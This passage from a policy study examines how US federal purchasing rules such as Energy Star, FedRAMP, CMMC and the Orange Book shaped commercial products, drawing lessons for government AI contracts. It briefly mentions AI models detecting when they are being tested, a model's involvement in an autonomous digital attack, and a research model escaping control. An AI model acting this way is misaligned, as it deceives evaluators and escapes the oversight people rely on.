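Manufacturers complied quickly and mostly sold the same machines to everyone, so private buyers also got the hardware the government had asked for. Manufacturers had already developed power-saving chips and software for laptops, so adding the feature to desktops cost little, and a separate federal model would not have been worth the trouble. Simcoe and Toffel cite a 2003 study suggesting that the federal preference for labeled computers also encouraged innovation in energy-efficient electronics. But nearly every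 large manufacturer sold to the government, which leaves no good comparison group, and the label was already a year old when the order came. The effects of the label, the order and progress in laptops therefore cannot be separated.

The hardware saved less energy than it could have. Many offices turned power management off because it could interrupt network connections or overnight software updates. In the early 2000s, researchers from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory surveyed American offices after working hours. Most of the monitors that staff had left on were in low-power mode, but most of the desktop computers were running at full power. A purchasing rule can lead manufacturers to build in a feature without preventing customers from disabling the feature. Customers could also disable an AI safeguard that came as an optional setting.

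Standby power is the electricity that a television or printer uses while it appears to be off. In July 2001 President Bush ordered federal agencies to buy products that used no more than one watt in standby, where these were available and cost-effective. New products now use much less standby power than they did then, but the order probably explains only part of the drop. It may have helped to show that one watt was practical. However, the European Union made one watt a legal limit for most household and office equipment from 2010 and halved it from 2013, and manufacturers that sold worldwide had to meet that limit whatever American agencies bought.

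### How much the label saved

GAO reported that by 2009 Energy Star covered more than 60 product categories and 40,000 models from 2,400 manufacturers. Since 2005, federal law had required agencies, with narrow exceptions, to buy products that carried the label or that the Department of Energy had designated as efficient. According to its own figures, the program saved Americans more than $19 billion on utility bills in 2008 and prevented 43 million metric tons of greenhouse gas emissions.

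Such a figure depends heavily on what people would have bought without the label. Suppose a million households buy a labeled refrigerator that uses $15 less electricity a year than a standard one. Together they save $15 million a year, but if 600,000 of them would have chosen the same refrigerator anyway, only $6 million of that is due to the label.

Independent research reaches more cautious conclusions. In *How consumers respond to product certification and the value of energy information* (2018), the economist Sébastien Houde used US refrigerator sales to study how buyers responded to the simple Energy Star label and to EnergyGuide, a mandatory label that gives each model's estimated running cost. He found that Energy Star led some buyers to think about energy when they otherwise wouldn't have. Others may have relied on it instead of reading the more accurate running costs. A large share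 of buyers ignored both labels. Those who relied on Energy Star were willing to pay much more for it than the value of the electricity it saved them. The label's net effect on energy use is therefore ambiguous, although its marketing clearly succeeded.

### How manufacturers responded to the pass mark

For large appliances, the EPA usually requires a model to use a certain percentage less electricity than the federal limit to earn the label. A refrigerator's limit depends on its size, where the freezer is and whether it makes ice. If the limit is 400 kilowatt-hours a year for a small model and 700 for a large one, and the label requires 20 percent less, the large model can earn the label at 560 kilowatt-hours. That is far more electricity than an unlabeled small model uses, even at its legal limit.

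The EPA raised the threshold for labeling refrigerators from 10 to 15 percent in January 2004 and to 20 percent in April 2008. It usually announced a new threshold a year ahead, and any model that fell short lost its label when the threshold took effect.

Houde (2022), in *Bunching with the Stars*, tracked the efficiency of full-size refrigerators on the American market through both increases in the label's pass mark. Most models just met either the legal minimum or the pass mark. Whenever the EPA announced a higher mark, manufacturers brought out models that met it within the year and later discontinued those that had lost the label. The cluster of models at the pass mark moved each time the mark did, so the label very likely caused it.

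Few refrigerators did much better than the mark unless a higher mark was coming, as pass-mark theory predicts. Houde also suggests that manufacturers may hold back improvements so that the EPA won't raise the mark as far. A government that used a pass mark for AI would have to keep raising it, and AI models change much faster than refrigerators.

Each manufacturer tended to sell both labeled and unlabeled refrigerators, and labeled models cost 1 to 6 percent more than they would have without the label. Houde attributes this to companies using the label to separate buyers who will pay extra for it from those who won't. The label did affect the market, because the share of models that met its standard grew while each version of the standard was in force. But buyers who didn't care about the label could still buy a refrigerator that only just met the legal minimum.

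### Fictitious products and outside testing

For most of Energy Star's history, a manufacturer could get the label for a product by sending the EPA a list of models that met the requirement. Between June 2009 and March 2010, GAO tested this system by inventing four companies and submitting 20 products that didn't exist. Energy Star certified 15 of them, rejected two, and hadn't responded to the other three submissions when the investigation ended.

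Investigators got Energy Star to approve a fictitious computer monitor within 30 minutes and to list a refrigerator on its website within 24 hours. Graham's *Energy Star Approval Gets Tougher* reports that, according to Jonathan Meyer, one of the investigators, the team tried odder products after ordinary ones went through without real scrutiny. Energy Star certified one of these, a gasoline-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. Two of the fictitious companies heard from real businesses that wanted to buy their products after seeing the companies on the list of Energy Star partners.

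Independent verification worked better, but Energy Star required it for only four of the 20 products. For two of those, a firm chosen by Energy Star had to do the verifying, and GAO found this control effective. For another, the investigators got around the requirement by stating that their product met a safety standard. GAO tested only the approval stage, and officials replied that later checks on products in stores, along with manufacturers' tests of their rivals' products, kept the label reliable. In earlier reviews, inspectors general had doubted that these controls were enough.

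Later in 2010, the EPA moved toward independent testing and third-party certification. Manufacturers objected to the burden, and Houde describes the result as a hybrid in which some products need an outside certifier and others still qualify from a manufacturer's list. The dispute over who should pay for the checks has continued, and the first Trump administration proposed funding the program through a fee on manufacturers. Houde's simulations suggest that consumers would pay almost all of the fee through higher prices, while profits would hardly change.

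The EPA had planned to shut down Energy Star, according to a New York Times report cited in the American Action Forum's *The Competitive Effects of Energy Star*, but by September 2026 the EPA and the Department of Energy were finalizing a transition plan for the program. Freedman (2026), in *Supporters hopeful as DOE, EPA finalize Energy Star transition plan*, reported that one supporter was encouraged by the Department of Energy's record with a similar partnership, which suggests that the department will take a larger role.

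A second change could affect the Energy Star pass marks. The Department of Energy's *Trump Administration Moves to Permanently End Green New Scam Appliance Mandates* (2026) announced a proposed rule in June to end appliance mandates that the department blames for higher costs. Many of the pass marks are defined as a percentage improvement on the federal minimum, so if a minimum disappeared, the program would need a new baseline for that product.

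### Which conditions carry over to AI

A laboratory can measure a refrigerator's electricity use with a meter, and a second laboratory should get nearly the same number. Some demands on AI developers are almost as easy to check, such as whether a developer encrypts customers' data or keeps its logs for a year. It's much harder to measure whether a model would help a determined stranger make a weapon, because the answer depends on which prompts the tester thinks of. GAO's report mentions findings that manufacturers may use computer controls to manipulate an appliance's results even on metered tests. AI models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, which makes a good result harder to trust.

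Officials who want fewer safeguards have an easier job, because an agency can check that a developer has removed a restriction more easily than it can check that a restriction is strong. An official whose lawful request is refused sees the refusal at once, but the agency may never find out that a clever attacker could get past the same model's safeguards.

Compliance with Energy Star was cheap because manufacturers could reuse work they had already done. They adapted laptop technology for desktop computers, and federal law already required them to measure the energy use of appliances. Many AI developers likewise already have security controls that large private customers insist on, so an agency that asks for the same controls will get them cheaply, but its demand will have changed very little. Changing which requests a model refuses would cost more, so a developer would probably build a separate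 government edition rather than change the model for every customer.

The 1993 computer order also affected what private buyers got, because making one design was cheaper than making two. Refrigerator makers did better by selling labeled and unlabeled models side by side. AI developers are more like the refrigerator makers, since they already offer models in several sizes and configurations, including government editions such as Claude Gov. A government that wanted a wider effect could set a condition that covers the whole company, as Executive Order 11246 did. For example, it might require a developer to protect the weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) of all its models, including those it never sells to government. Complying would cost the developer more, though, and it might give up the contract if its government revenue were small.

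Energy Star dealt with 2,400 manufacturers, but only a handful of companies train the leading AI models. An agency that rejects one refrigerator can buy a similar one, but switching AI models may be slow and expensive once an agency has built its systems around one. Manufacturers of similar products can also test one another's goods, and complaints from competitors led to a 2008 agreement between the Department of Energy and LG over how to test some of LG's refrigerators. AI developers can test their rivals' public models in the same way, but they can't buy a rival's government edition or inspect its internal security. With so few developers, a statistical study like Miller's would have almost no comparison group.

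LEED's spread through suppliers may carry over better. Cloud companies, security assessors and firms that test models work for private clients as well as for government, just as the Californian architects did. If a federal rule leads fifty assessors to learn how to check a model for data leaks, a bank can hire one of them. If Miller's explanation is right, some of the developers' own investments should last too. When a federal contract ends, a company can quickly restore the old wording of its usage policy, but it will probably keep the security team it hired and the data centers it rebuilt to win the contract.

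## Audits of FedRAMP and contractor security rules

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) is closer to AI purchasing than appliance labels are, because it covers online software that companies sell to both government and private customers. OMB set it up in 2011 to vet cloud services, in which a provider runs computers or software that customers use over the internet. GSA manages the program and aims to have one security check serve every agency. A chatbot that a developer hosts for federal staff is a cloud service and normally goes through the same process.

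### How a service gets approved

Most of the services now on the market went through the process that GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) describes, which starts by rating the harm a breach could do. A service's impact level is low if the effects on an agency would be limited, moderate if they would be serious, and high if they could be severe or catastrophic, as in systems for police, hospitals or emergency services. In April 2023, about three-quarters of authorizations were at the moderate level.

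Each level has a baseline, a list of security controls that the provider must put in place. A control might require staff to prove their identity in two ways before logging in, or require encryption of stored data. The consultancy Elevate Consult counts roughly 125 to 156 controls in the class that replaced the low level and about 325 in the class that replaced the moderate level.

The provider writes a plan showing how it meets each control, then hires an accredited outside firm to test the service. The firm reports any weaknesses, and the provider plans how to fix them. An agency that wants the service, known as its sponsor, reviews these documents and, if it accepts the remaining risk, issues an authorization to operate. FedRAMP's office then carries out its own review and lists the service in a public marketplace. Other agencies can reuse the documents, but each must issue its own authorization.

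After approval, the provider must send agencies monthly updates on weaknesses and repairs, and core controls must be retested at least once a year. In the survey for GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019), 21 of 23 agencies thought this monitoring needed improvement. The updates came in copy-protected files that didn't work with agencies' automated security tools, so staff had to review them manually.

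Providers choose and pay their assessors, so they have a reason to look for lenient ones, as Lerner and Tirole's model of competing certifiers would predict. One provider told GAO that an assessor's reading of the rules could significantly raise its costs, and another had struggled to find an assessor that suited its priorities and budget. The agency makes the final decision, so it can limit the damage a lenient assessor does if it has time to read the file critically. Five of the six agencies GAO questioned said they lacked the money, staff or time to sponsor a service.

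In 2019 GAO examined ten systems at four agencies and found that three of the agencies hadn't consistently prepared letters authorizing the cloud services they used.

### How many, how long and how much

By April 2023 FedRAMP had approved 300 services. The 24 major federal agencies had issued 1,478 authorizations to use them, up from 926 in July 2019 and 390 in June 2017. Approvals then sped up. The program approved 49 providers in fiscal 2024, according to FedScoop. GSA (2025) counted 114 approvals for fiscal 2025 by July of that year and 124 by late August. MeriTalk's *FedRAMP hits 500 authorized cloud services* reports that the total reached 500 in 2026.

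Official figures on waiting times show a similar improvement. FedRAMP claimed to have cut the average wait from 24 months to 12, according to Route Fifty's *FedRAMP use grows, but not enough, GAO says* (2019). By August 2025, GSA's estimate was about five weeks, down from an average of more than a year in 2024, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025). FedRAMP (2025) reported an even shorter time, 30 days or less from submission to authorization, but that figure excludes the months a provider may spend rebuilding its service and writing documents before it applies.

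The cost data are much less reliable, partly because providers counted different expenses. GAO asked 13 providers what they had spent on authorizations between 2020 and 2022. Eight gave estimates, which ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million and totaled $12.4 million. One provider's figure of about $367,000 covered only its outside assessor. A small business that also counted staff, contractors and new infrastructure estimated $3 million.

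Agencies also tracked their costs inconsistently. The Department of Veterans Affairs estimated its costs at about $380,000 for each of the 27 services it had sponsored, the Small Business Administration estimated $18,000 for each of its two, and the Department of Labor hadn't tracked its costs at all. OMB wanted to make FedRAMP cheaper but had never told agencies which costs to record. GAO concluded that OMB couldn't tell whether it was meeting that goal.

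Even the highest of these figures, $3.7 million, would be trivial for a leading AI developer; it is less than 0.1 percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. But a startup with one interested agency might reasonably decide that selling to the government wasn't worth the trouble.

### Agencies that used unapproved services

OMB told agencies to use FedRAMP for all their cloud services by June 2014. Five years later, 15 of the 24 major agencies told GAO they didn't always do so. One used 90 unapproved services, and the other 14 used a total of 157. Of the 47 cloud providers that responded, 31 said agencies had used their unapproved services.

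In early 2023, nine agencies reported to OMB that they were using unapproved services. One was GSA, which runs FedRAMP. Veterans Affairs and the Treasury weren't among the nine, but officials at both told GAO that they had used such services, some of them older than FedRAMP and some designed for a particular need. This suggests that the reports to OMB were incomplete, though the two sets of answers may refer to different periods. GAO blamed the continuing use partly on OMB, which had failed to monitor whether agencies complied.

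If agencies buy unapproved services anyway, a provider that refuses to comply loses less profit from government sales than it would if agencies followed the rules. Providers can also delay the expense of getting approved. Edwards (2026) reported in *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids* that Veterans Affairs doesn't require a company to have approval before it wins a cloud contract.

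FedRAMP's effect on security is uncertain. Of the 22 agencies that gave GAO an opinion in 2019, 11 thought the program had made their data more secure, 10 saw no difference, and one thought its data had become less secure because the agency had lost control over it. GAO didn't test these opinions against records of breaches.

### Better clouds or separate ones

In *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*, Schoemaker (2024), then a fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, claims that companies often extend federal security requirements to their commercial business. The paper also credits government purchasing with making the federal cybersecurity framework a "de facto standard" worldwide, citing a summary of public comments on the framework. But private companies adopt the framework voluntarily, so its popularity is weak evidence for the effect of purchasing rules.

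Providers' accounts to GAO suggest more separation between commercial and federal services. Several had built their services for commercial customers and found it a major effort to re-engineer them for government. Four said they had to duplicate capabilities, such as the systems that find and fix security flaws, in their commercial and federal environments. GAO had asked about difficulties, so providers that improved one shared cloud may have had less reason to mention doing so.

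FedRAMP left cloud companies free to choose whether to build separate government editions, and two of the three largest did. Amazon opened GovCloud, a separate region for government, in 2011. Microsoft followed in 2014 with Azure Government, which runs in American data centers kept apart from its commercial ones. Microsoft also obtained a high-level FedRAMP authorization for its ordinary American regions. Google mostly avoided a separate cloud and sought approval for its ordinary data centers, adding software controls over where federal data is stored and which staff can access it.

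A separate cloud can still share a good deal with the main one. In July 2025, ProPublica reported that engineers in China were helping Microsoft maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems. Americans with security clearances, known as "digital escorts", entered the engineers' commands but often lacked the skill to judge what they did. Within days, Microsoft said it had stopped using China-based engineers on the Pentagon's systems. It announced no similar change for commercial customers.

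In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China read email at the State and Commerce departments. The State Department noticed because it paid extra for detailed activity logs, which customers on cheaper plans didn't get. After public criticism and talks with the federal cybersecurity agency, Microsoft promised to give customers worldwide more of these logs at no extra charge. The promise extended beyond government customers, but it probably owed more to embarrassment over the break-in than to any FedRAMP control.

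Defense contractors are a useful test of the theory because they are private customers that need an approved product. Pentagon rules require them to keep certain sensitive information only in clouds that meet FedRAMP's moderate baseline or an equivalent. In the worked example, such customers gave a developer its strongest reason to change the main product. Microsoft instead sells these contractors GCC High, the edition of its office software it built for government work, which keeps their business without changing what other companies buy.

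OpenAI has taken a similar approach. Its help page, *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*, describes a version with tighter access restrictions and fewer features than the commercial one. Customers can't convert an existing ChatGPT Enterprise workspace and must start a new one. Software that calls the models has to use a separate government address. Web search uses stored copies of pages rather than the live internet. But the models generally come from the same latest family that private customers use, so the government edition differs mainly in the software and servers around them. OpenAI aims to narrow the remaining gap in features.

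How far a control spreads probably depends on what it covers. A rule about who may enter a data center or administer a server applies to a place, so a provider can comply by setting up a separate site. A rule about how the software encrypts data is harder to confine, because maintaining two versions of the code is expensive.

### FedRAMP 20x and the priority route for AI

In March 2025 GSA announced FedRAMP 20x, a redesign that replaces long written descriptions of a provider's security with evidence on "Key Security Indicators", much of it supplied automatically. For example, a provider that once wrote a paragraph about its login policy might now send data showing that every administrator's account requires two proofs of identity.

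The redesign also removes the need for a sponsoring agency, because FedRAMP certifies the service directly, according to the assessment firm Schellman's *Navigating CMMC and FedRAMP Together*. Providers had told GAO that sponsors were hard to find. But GSA credited the 20x pilot with only four of the 114 approvals it announced in August 2025, so that year's record increase came mainly from faster work on the old process.

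Full rules followed in June 2026. They replaced the three impact levels with four classes: A for newcomers, and B, C and D for the old low, moderate and high levels. They also renamed "FedRAMP authorization" to "FedRAMP certification" to avoid confusion with an agency's own authorization to operate, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). The rules bind everyone from January 1, 2027, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026). FedRAMP will stop taking new applications under the old process in June 2027, and existing approvals will last until at least the end of 2028.

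According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change*, providers now largely define and justify their own security methods. This could let a good engineering team use better methods than the old list allowed. It also gives suppliers more say over what the rules mean, which was one of Sanchez-Graells's main objections to regulating AI through purchasing.

FedRAMP (2026) accepts a SOC 2 Type II report for Class A, the entry level. Many software companies already commission this audit to reassure business customers, so at this level the government is mostly accepting a standard that private buyers had already imposed. Once a Class A company has a federal customer, it has 12 months to begin moving to a higher class.

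FedRAMP gave AI services a priority route in August 2025. To qualify, a service had to offer a conversational AI for routine use by federal workers. FedRAMP (2025) also required business features such as single sign-on, protection of customers' data, a listing on GSA's purchasing schedule, and either demand from at least five major agencies or a recommendation from the government's council of chief information officers. The provider had to be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months.

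ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the priority list, and OpenAI planned to complete a low-level authorization by early November 2025. OpenAI (2026) announced a moderate-level authorization for ChatGPT Enterprise and its platform for software developers on April 27, 2026. Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*, reported in early November that the search company Perplexity had become the first to complete Class C under the full new rules. By then, Google's Gemini for Government held a Class B pilot certification. Anthropic, which had obtained an authorization for Claude in 2025 before the government excluded it, had begun the 20x process.

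FedRAMP claims that agencies already use the pilot services widely, but Will quotes its admission that it "lacks the necessary data" to show this in its marketplace. GAO had earlier made much the same complaint about the program's data on costs and use.

### What approval leaves out

FedRAMP assessments cover the environment in which a model runs. An assessor can check whether the provider encrypts data, limits staff access and fixes known flaws. None of the criteria for the AI priority route concerns the model's behavior, such as whether its answers are accurate, which requests it refuses, or how easily a user can get it to do something harmful.

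A developer can also put a new model into a service that already has approval. OpenAI offered agencies GPT-5.5 when it announced its authorization in April 2026, and by August they could use GPT-5.6 through the same service. Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that the newer models arrived weeks after one of OpenAI's advanced models was involved in an autonomous digital attack. The attack shows that approval of the service is not a judgment of the model inside it, but not that the service was unsafe for agencies.

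An agency could consider the model's behavior when deciding whether to grant its own authorization to operate. FedRAMP's file would be of little help, and the agency would need staff who could test a model.

FedRAMP is more relevant to the theft of model weights, since a service that is hard to break into also protects the weights it holds. But when a developer runs the same model in a government edition and a commercial one, a thief can steal the weights from whichever is less secure. A strong government edition then does little to protect the weights unless the agency also sets a company-wide condition.

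### From self-attestation to certification at the Pentagon

In 2017, the Pentagon began requiring suppliers that hold sensitive but unclassified information, such as drawings of weapon parts, to follow a set of security practices. At first, suppliers only had to state that they complied. Schoemaker reports that a 2019 audit of nine contractors found that they did not meet many of the requirements, including some of the most basic.

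The Pentagon then distinguished three levels of confidence in a supplier: low if it had assessed itself, medium if officials had reviewed its security plan and interviewed it, and high if they had checked on site. A 2022 Pentagon report on audits of 117 suppliers still identified hundreds of unmet requirements. In a survey of 300 defense suppliers that year, 70 percent claimed to comply based on their own assessment, but only 13 percent met the minimum standard, so at least 171 of the 210 claims were wrong.

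False claims do carry some risk. MORSECORP, a defense contractor in Massachusetts, told the Pentagon in 2021 that its security score was 104 out of 110. In 2022 its own consultant found that the true score was minus 142, and the company took almost a year to correct the record. In 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle a Justice Department case. If the survey was roughly right, most suppliers with false claims on file had little reason to expect a similar penalty.

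The Pentagon's main remedy was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), in which outside assessors inspect a supplier's systems. The original plan would have required most suppliers to pass an inspection before bidding. Industry objected to the burden. Frank Kendall, who later became Secretary of the Air Force, argued that private assessors would be deciding which companies could compete for government work, a decision he said belonged to the government. After receiving 850 public comments, the Pentagon cut the number of suppliers needing an outside audit from 221,286 to 78,085.

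The draft rule estimated that a self-assessment would cost a company about $14,300 a year and an outside certification about $37,000. Across roughly 80,000 companies, the difference comes to $1.8 billion a year. These figures cover only assessment and certification, and companies would also have to pay for the security measures.

CMMC requirements began to appear in new contracts in November 2025. Most suppliers could still assess themselves during the first year, and the Pentagon scheduled wider use of outside certification to start on November 10, 2026. On that schedule, the Pentagon took nine years to go from a mandatory rule to routine outside checks. It's too early to know whether the checks have improved security.

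CMMC applies to the systems that handle the government's information, so a contractor can also limit its effect. Many move their Pentagon work into an "enclave", a walled-off part of the company network. An enclave is the contractor's equivalent of a government edition. A company that makes parts for both fighter jets and airliners can protect the fighter drawings and leave the rest of its network unchanged.

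### What these rules suggest for AI contracts

Schoemaker argues that the government should expect AI suppliers to behave much as these contractors did and should decide in advance which suppliers to audit. Audits are expensive, so the level of checking should depend on the harm a system could do. Schoemaker criticizes OMB's 2024 guidance on AI, since replaced, for applying the same minimum rules to a robot arm that sorts goods on an assembly line and to AI that guides a missile.

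Officials also need training before a rule takes effect. The Pentagon made its security practices mandatory in 2017 but didn't formally require training for its staff until 2020. In 2023 its inspector general found that employees still weren't completing the training consistently. Judging an AI supplier's safety claims is likely to be harder than checking how a contractor labels its files.

The study recommends that outside auditors help with AI assessments but that the government keep the final decision. It predicts that these audits would resemble FedRAMP more than CMMC, because an auditor would examine one AI product instead of a whole company. That seems right for the servers behind a chatbot, but some risks arise inside the company, such as an employee stealing the weights or a research model escaping control before anyone sells it. To check for those, an auditor would have to inspect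 the company, at a cost closer to CMMC's.

Another recommendation is to require AI suppliers to report incidents, as Pentagon contractors must when someone breaches their systems. This might do more for private customers than most contract terms, because a flaw that a supplier has to report to an agency may also affect a bank that uses the same model.

### The secure-software attestation and its withdrawal

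The government also tried self-attestation for almost all the software it buys. In September 2022 OMB told agencies to obtain a signed statement from each software producer that it followed certain secure development practices. These included protecting the computers used to build the software and checking for known flaws before release. The standard form came out in March 2024, and agencies had to collect it for critical software that June and for other software in September.

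This rule had a better chance of helping private customers than FedRAMP did. A software company usually builds one program for all its customers and can't easily secure its development process for government alone, so any improvement would benefit private customers too. But agencies mostly relied on companies' signed statements, and the Pentagon's experience suggests that many of those statements would have been wrong.

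In January 2025, in his last week in office, President Biden ordered officials to start verifying the statements. President Trump canceled the verification plan in June. In January 2026 OMB withdrew the requirement, calling it unproven and burdensome, and let each agency decide what assurance to seek. Agencies may still ask for the form.

Suppliers' behavior since then is hard to observe because they sent their forms to agencies or a government database, and the forms recorded promises about practices that outsiders couldn't see. If the suppliers resemble the contractors in Miller's study, they will have kept the code-scanning tools they paid for and dropped only the legal review and the executive's signature.

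If suppliers keep scanning their code, the American form may be only a small part of the reason. Large private customers ask for similar practices, and from December 2027 the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will legally require many of them for software sold there. A supplier that sells only in the United States, mostly to agencies that no longer ask for the form, would be a better test of its effect.

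## Three earlier attempts to steer computing through federal purchasing

Between 1983 and 1996, the US government tried three times to change ordinary computer products through its agencies' purchases. It wanted operating systems that protected secret information, networks that followed one international standard, and encrypted telephones that police could still wiretap. Each time, officials hoped private customers would get the same products. The first attempt partly worked, and the other two failed.

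### The Orange Book

By 1970 many people could use one large computer at the same time, but the Pentagon had no system it trusted to keep users without a security clearance out of classified files. A 1972 study for the Air Force estimated that lacking such a system cost $100 million a year. The military first paid contractors to build secure systems. In the late 1970s officials decided instead to grade the products that computer companies were already selling, as Lipner recounts in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015).

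The grading criteria came out in August 1983 in a book with an orange cover, and the National Computer Security Center's *Trusted Product Evaluations* dates their adoption as a Pentagon standard to December 1985. The classes ran from D, for minimal protection, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1, which required a mathematically verified design. A C2 system made each user log in, let a file's owner decide who could open it, recorded security-related actions, and cleared old data from storage before another user got the space. A B1 system added labels such as Secret and Top Secret and enforced them even against the owner's wishes.

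The center, part of the National Security Agency, expected companies to earn a C2 rating quickly, add labels to reach B1, and then build the far more secure systems the military wanted. By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had reached B2 or above. Digital Equipment, then a major computer maker, canceled its high-security system that year because too few customers wanted it. IBM had built a B2 system in the mid-1980s and gave it to a security consultancy instead of continuing to market it.

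Labels suited the military, whose documents already carried them. Banks worry at least as much about someone altering an account as about someone reading it, and the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) reported that many commercial users found the criteria's stress on secrecy excessive. Even military users struggled with the labels. Under the usual rules, a program that had opened a Top Secret message couldn't write an unclassified reply, because the reply might leak the message's contents. The Naval Research Laboratory tested an email system that followed such rules and found it almost unusable.

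Officials then set a lower target. A directive of July 1987, known as "C2 by '92", told agencies and their contractors that shared computers holding classified or sensitive information must have C2 protections by 1992. Agencies followed it unevenly. The National Academies' *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well* examined 30 federal requests for bids from 1989 and found that 13 specified access controls, six specified auditing, and five had no security requirements. The Air Force dropped a C2 requirement from one purchase of personal computers because no machines met it. Vendors could see that unrated products sold just as well, even to agencies that were supposed to buy rated ones.

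Getting a rating was also slow and unpredictable. IBM expected its RACF security software to earn C2, but in 1984 it got C1, apparently because IBM's engineers thought clearing reused storage would slow the computer too much. Evaluators began to demand design documents that the criteria didn't require at the lower classes, so companies hired people to write these for the evaluators. Ratings often arrived after a newer version had replaced the product.

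Companies nevertheless submitted more products. By Lipner's count, the center completed 20 evaluations through 1990 and 56 over the next eight years, including repeat evaluations of some products. The busiest year was 1994, two years after the deadline. Most major vendors had their standard operating systems evaluated, so an agency that bought a normal product usually got one with a C2 rating, and private customers got the same software. Microsoft's Windows NT earned a C2 rating in 1995, for a computer with no network connection, and its individual logins, file permissions and audit logs are still part of Windows.

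Private demand may have produced these features anyway. Companies had been buying add-on programs for logins and access control since the 1970s, well before the directive. Computers were also moving onto networks, where customers most often asked for security. Lipner, who had reviewed the criteria before publication, considers it an open question whether vendors would have added the C2 features without the government. He thinks the government was too small a customer to fundamentally change how they built products. The market-research firm INPUT's *Federal Computer Security Market 1995* (1995) estimated federal demand for computer security at $584 million that year, excluding classified processing. Reliable figures for the government's share of the market are scarce.

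The ratings also did little to show which products could withstand an attack. When independent researchers began publishing flaws in commercial software in the late 1990s, evaluated products did no better than others. An international scheme, the Common Criteria, replaced the Orange Book from 1999. In 2014 its American branch concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems weren't worth their cost. Many C2 features survive in the federal list of security controls that FedRAMP uses, but *Musings on a Book of Orange* argues that the emphasis on features drew attention away from whether they worked reliably.

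### GOSIP and the internet protocols

In the 1980s, computers from different manufacturers often couldn't exchange data. Two sets of networking rules, or protocols, seemed likely to solve the problem. International committees were writing one set, the Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) standards. Researchers with US government funding had developed the other, TCP/IP, which the internet still uses.

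Federal officials chose OSI. In September 1986, representatives of 19 government organizations began work on a common purchasing specification, the Government OSI Profile (GOSIP), according to History of Computer Communications' *The NBS in Action*. Even the Pentagon, a heavy user of TCP/IP, planned to make OSI its only mandatory standard within two years of GOSIP's approval. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, published the profile in 1988. From August 15, 1990, agencies had to specify it when buying network products. One stated aim of NIST's *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP)* (1991) was to stimulate the development of commercial OSI products.

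The federal share of the networking market isn't clear, but Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, Sweden and West Germany were publishing similar profiles and coordinating them with the American one. Manufacturers therefore had reason to expect large public orders in several countries.

Manufacturers duly built OSI products, and in April 1995 NIST was still listing ones that had passed its tests (Kailey, *Validated Products List*, 1995). Sun Microsystems, a leading workstation maker, had a whole team working on OSI and one engineer, Nowicki, on TCP/IP. Nowicki recalls in *GOSIP & compliance* (2022) that OSI brought in trivial revenue, while TCP/IP came free with every Sun computer. Sun's marketers called the OSI product "strategic", a word that became a Silicon Valley joke for a powerful person's pet project that made no money.

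Milo Medin, who ran a network at a NASA research center, had explained the loophole to Nowicki. The rule required suppliers to offer working OSI products but didn't require agencies to use them. NIST also let agencies buy other protocols alongside OSI "for the indefinite future", and agency heads could grant waivers if compliance would harm their mission or cost too much. An agency could therefore buy both OSI and TCP/IP and run TCP/IP. In 1994 Tech Monitor reported that, according to observers, most of the OSI technology bought under government rules had never been unwrapped. Agencies that used TCP/IP also had to plan a move to OSI, but a contractor who wrote one such plan for a military network was sure it had been shelved.

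TCP/IP was cheaper and already worked. When CERN, the European physics laboratory, looked into OSI software for a microprocessor in about 1983, licenses started at around $50,000. Carpenter (2022) recalls in the same email discussion that CERN adopted OSI as its official strategy in 1985 and publicly switched to TCP/IP in 1989. Even the Corporation for Open Systems, set up to promote OSI, ran TCP/IP on its own network because its Sun computers didn't yet support OSI.

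The Internet Hall of Fame (2015) blames OSI's failure on slow committees, built-in barriers to interoperability, and standards that nobody ever fully implemented. The Hall of Fame is not a neutral source, but engineers who connected rival products at trade shows also had constant trouble with OSI. Two federal research funders, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, had also backed the winning side, the internet, throughout the 1980s. In the mid-1980s, the Air Force invited bids for a large network built mostly from commercial TCP/IP products that had to work together. A rival bidder's protest ended the program, but Auerbach (2022), who worked on the winning bid, believes the program helped make TCP/IP commercially viable.

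By January 1994 a federal panel was recommending that agencies treat the internet's standards as equal to OSI. Medin was on the panel, according to NIST. Bradner (1994) wrote in *Not Just GOSIP Anymore* that engineers had been "voting with their designs for quite a while". The panel's final report in May concluded that no single set of protocols met all the government's needs. A year later, NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995) removed the requirement to specify GOSIP.

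### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted calls on an ordinary telephone. It borrowed features from a secure telephone that the same AT&T unit made for the government, so federal purchasing had already helped create it. Officials feared that criminals would use the device to defeat wiretaps, so the NSA quickly designed an alternative, the Clipper chip. The government persuaded AT&T to build the chip into its device before any standard existed.

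Clipper encrypted calls with an 80-bit key, much harder to guess than the 56-bit key in AT&T's original device. Each chip also had its own permanent key. Under an arrangement known as key escrow, the government would split a copy of that permanent key between the Commerce Department and the Treasury. At the start of a call, the chip sent an encrypted copy of the key for that conversation. Police with a court order could collect both halves of the permanent key, decrypt the conversation's key and listen.

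The White House announced the plan in April 1993, and NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) followed in February 1994. The standard was voluntary even for federal agencies, and the government had no power to impose it on private buyers without a new law. Officials relied on three incentives to spread it:

- The government promised to buy a significant number of AT&T's Clipper devices, which cost over $1,000 each. A guaranteed first customer would help the manufacturer cover its costs.
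- Companies could export Clipper products freely but needed a special license, which officials made clear they wouldn't grant, to export strong encryption without escrow. A company that wanted one design for the world therefore had a reason to choose Clipper.
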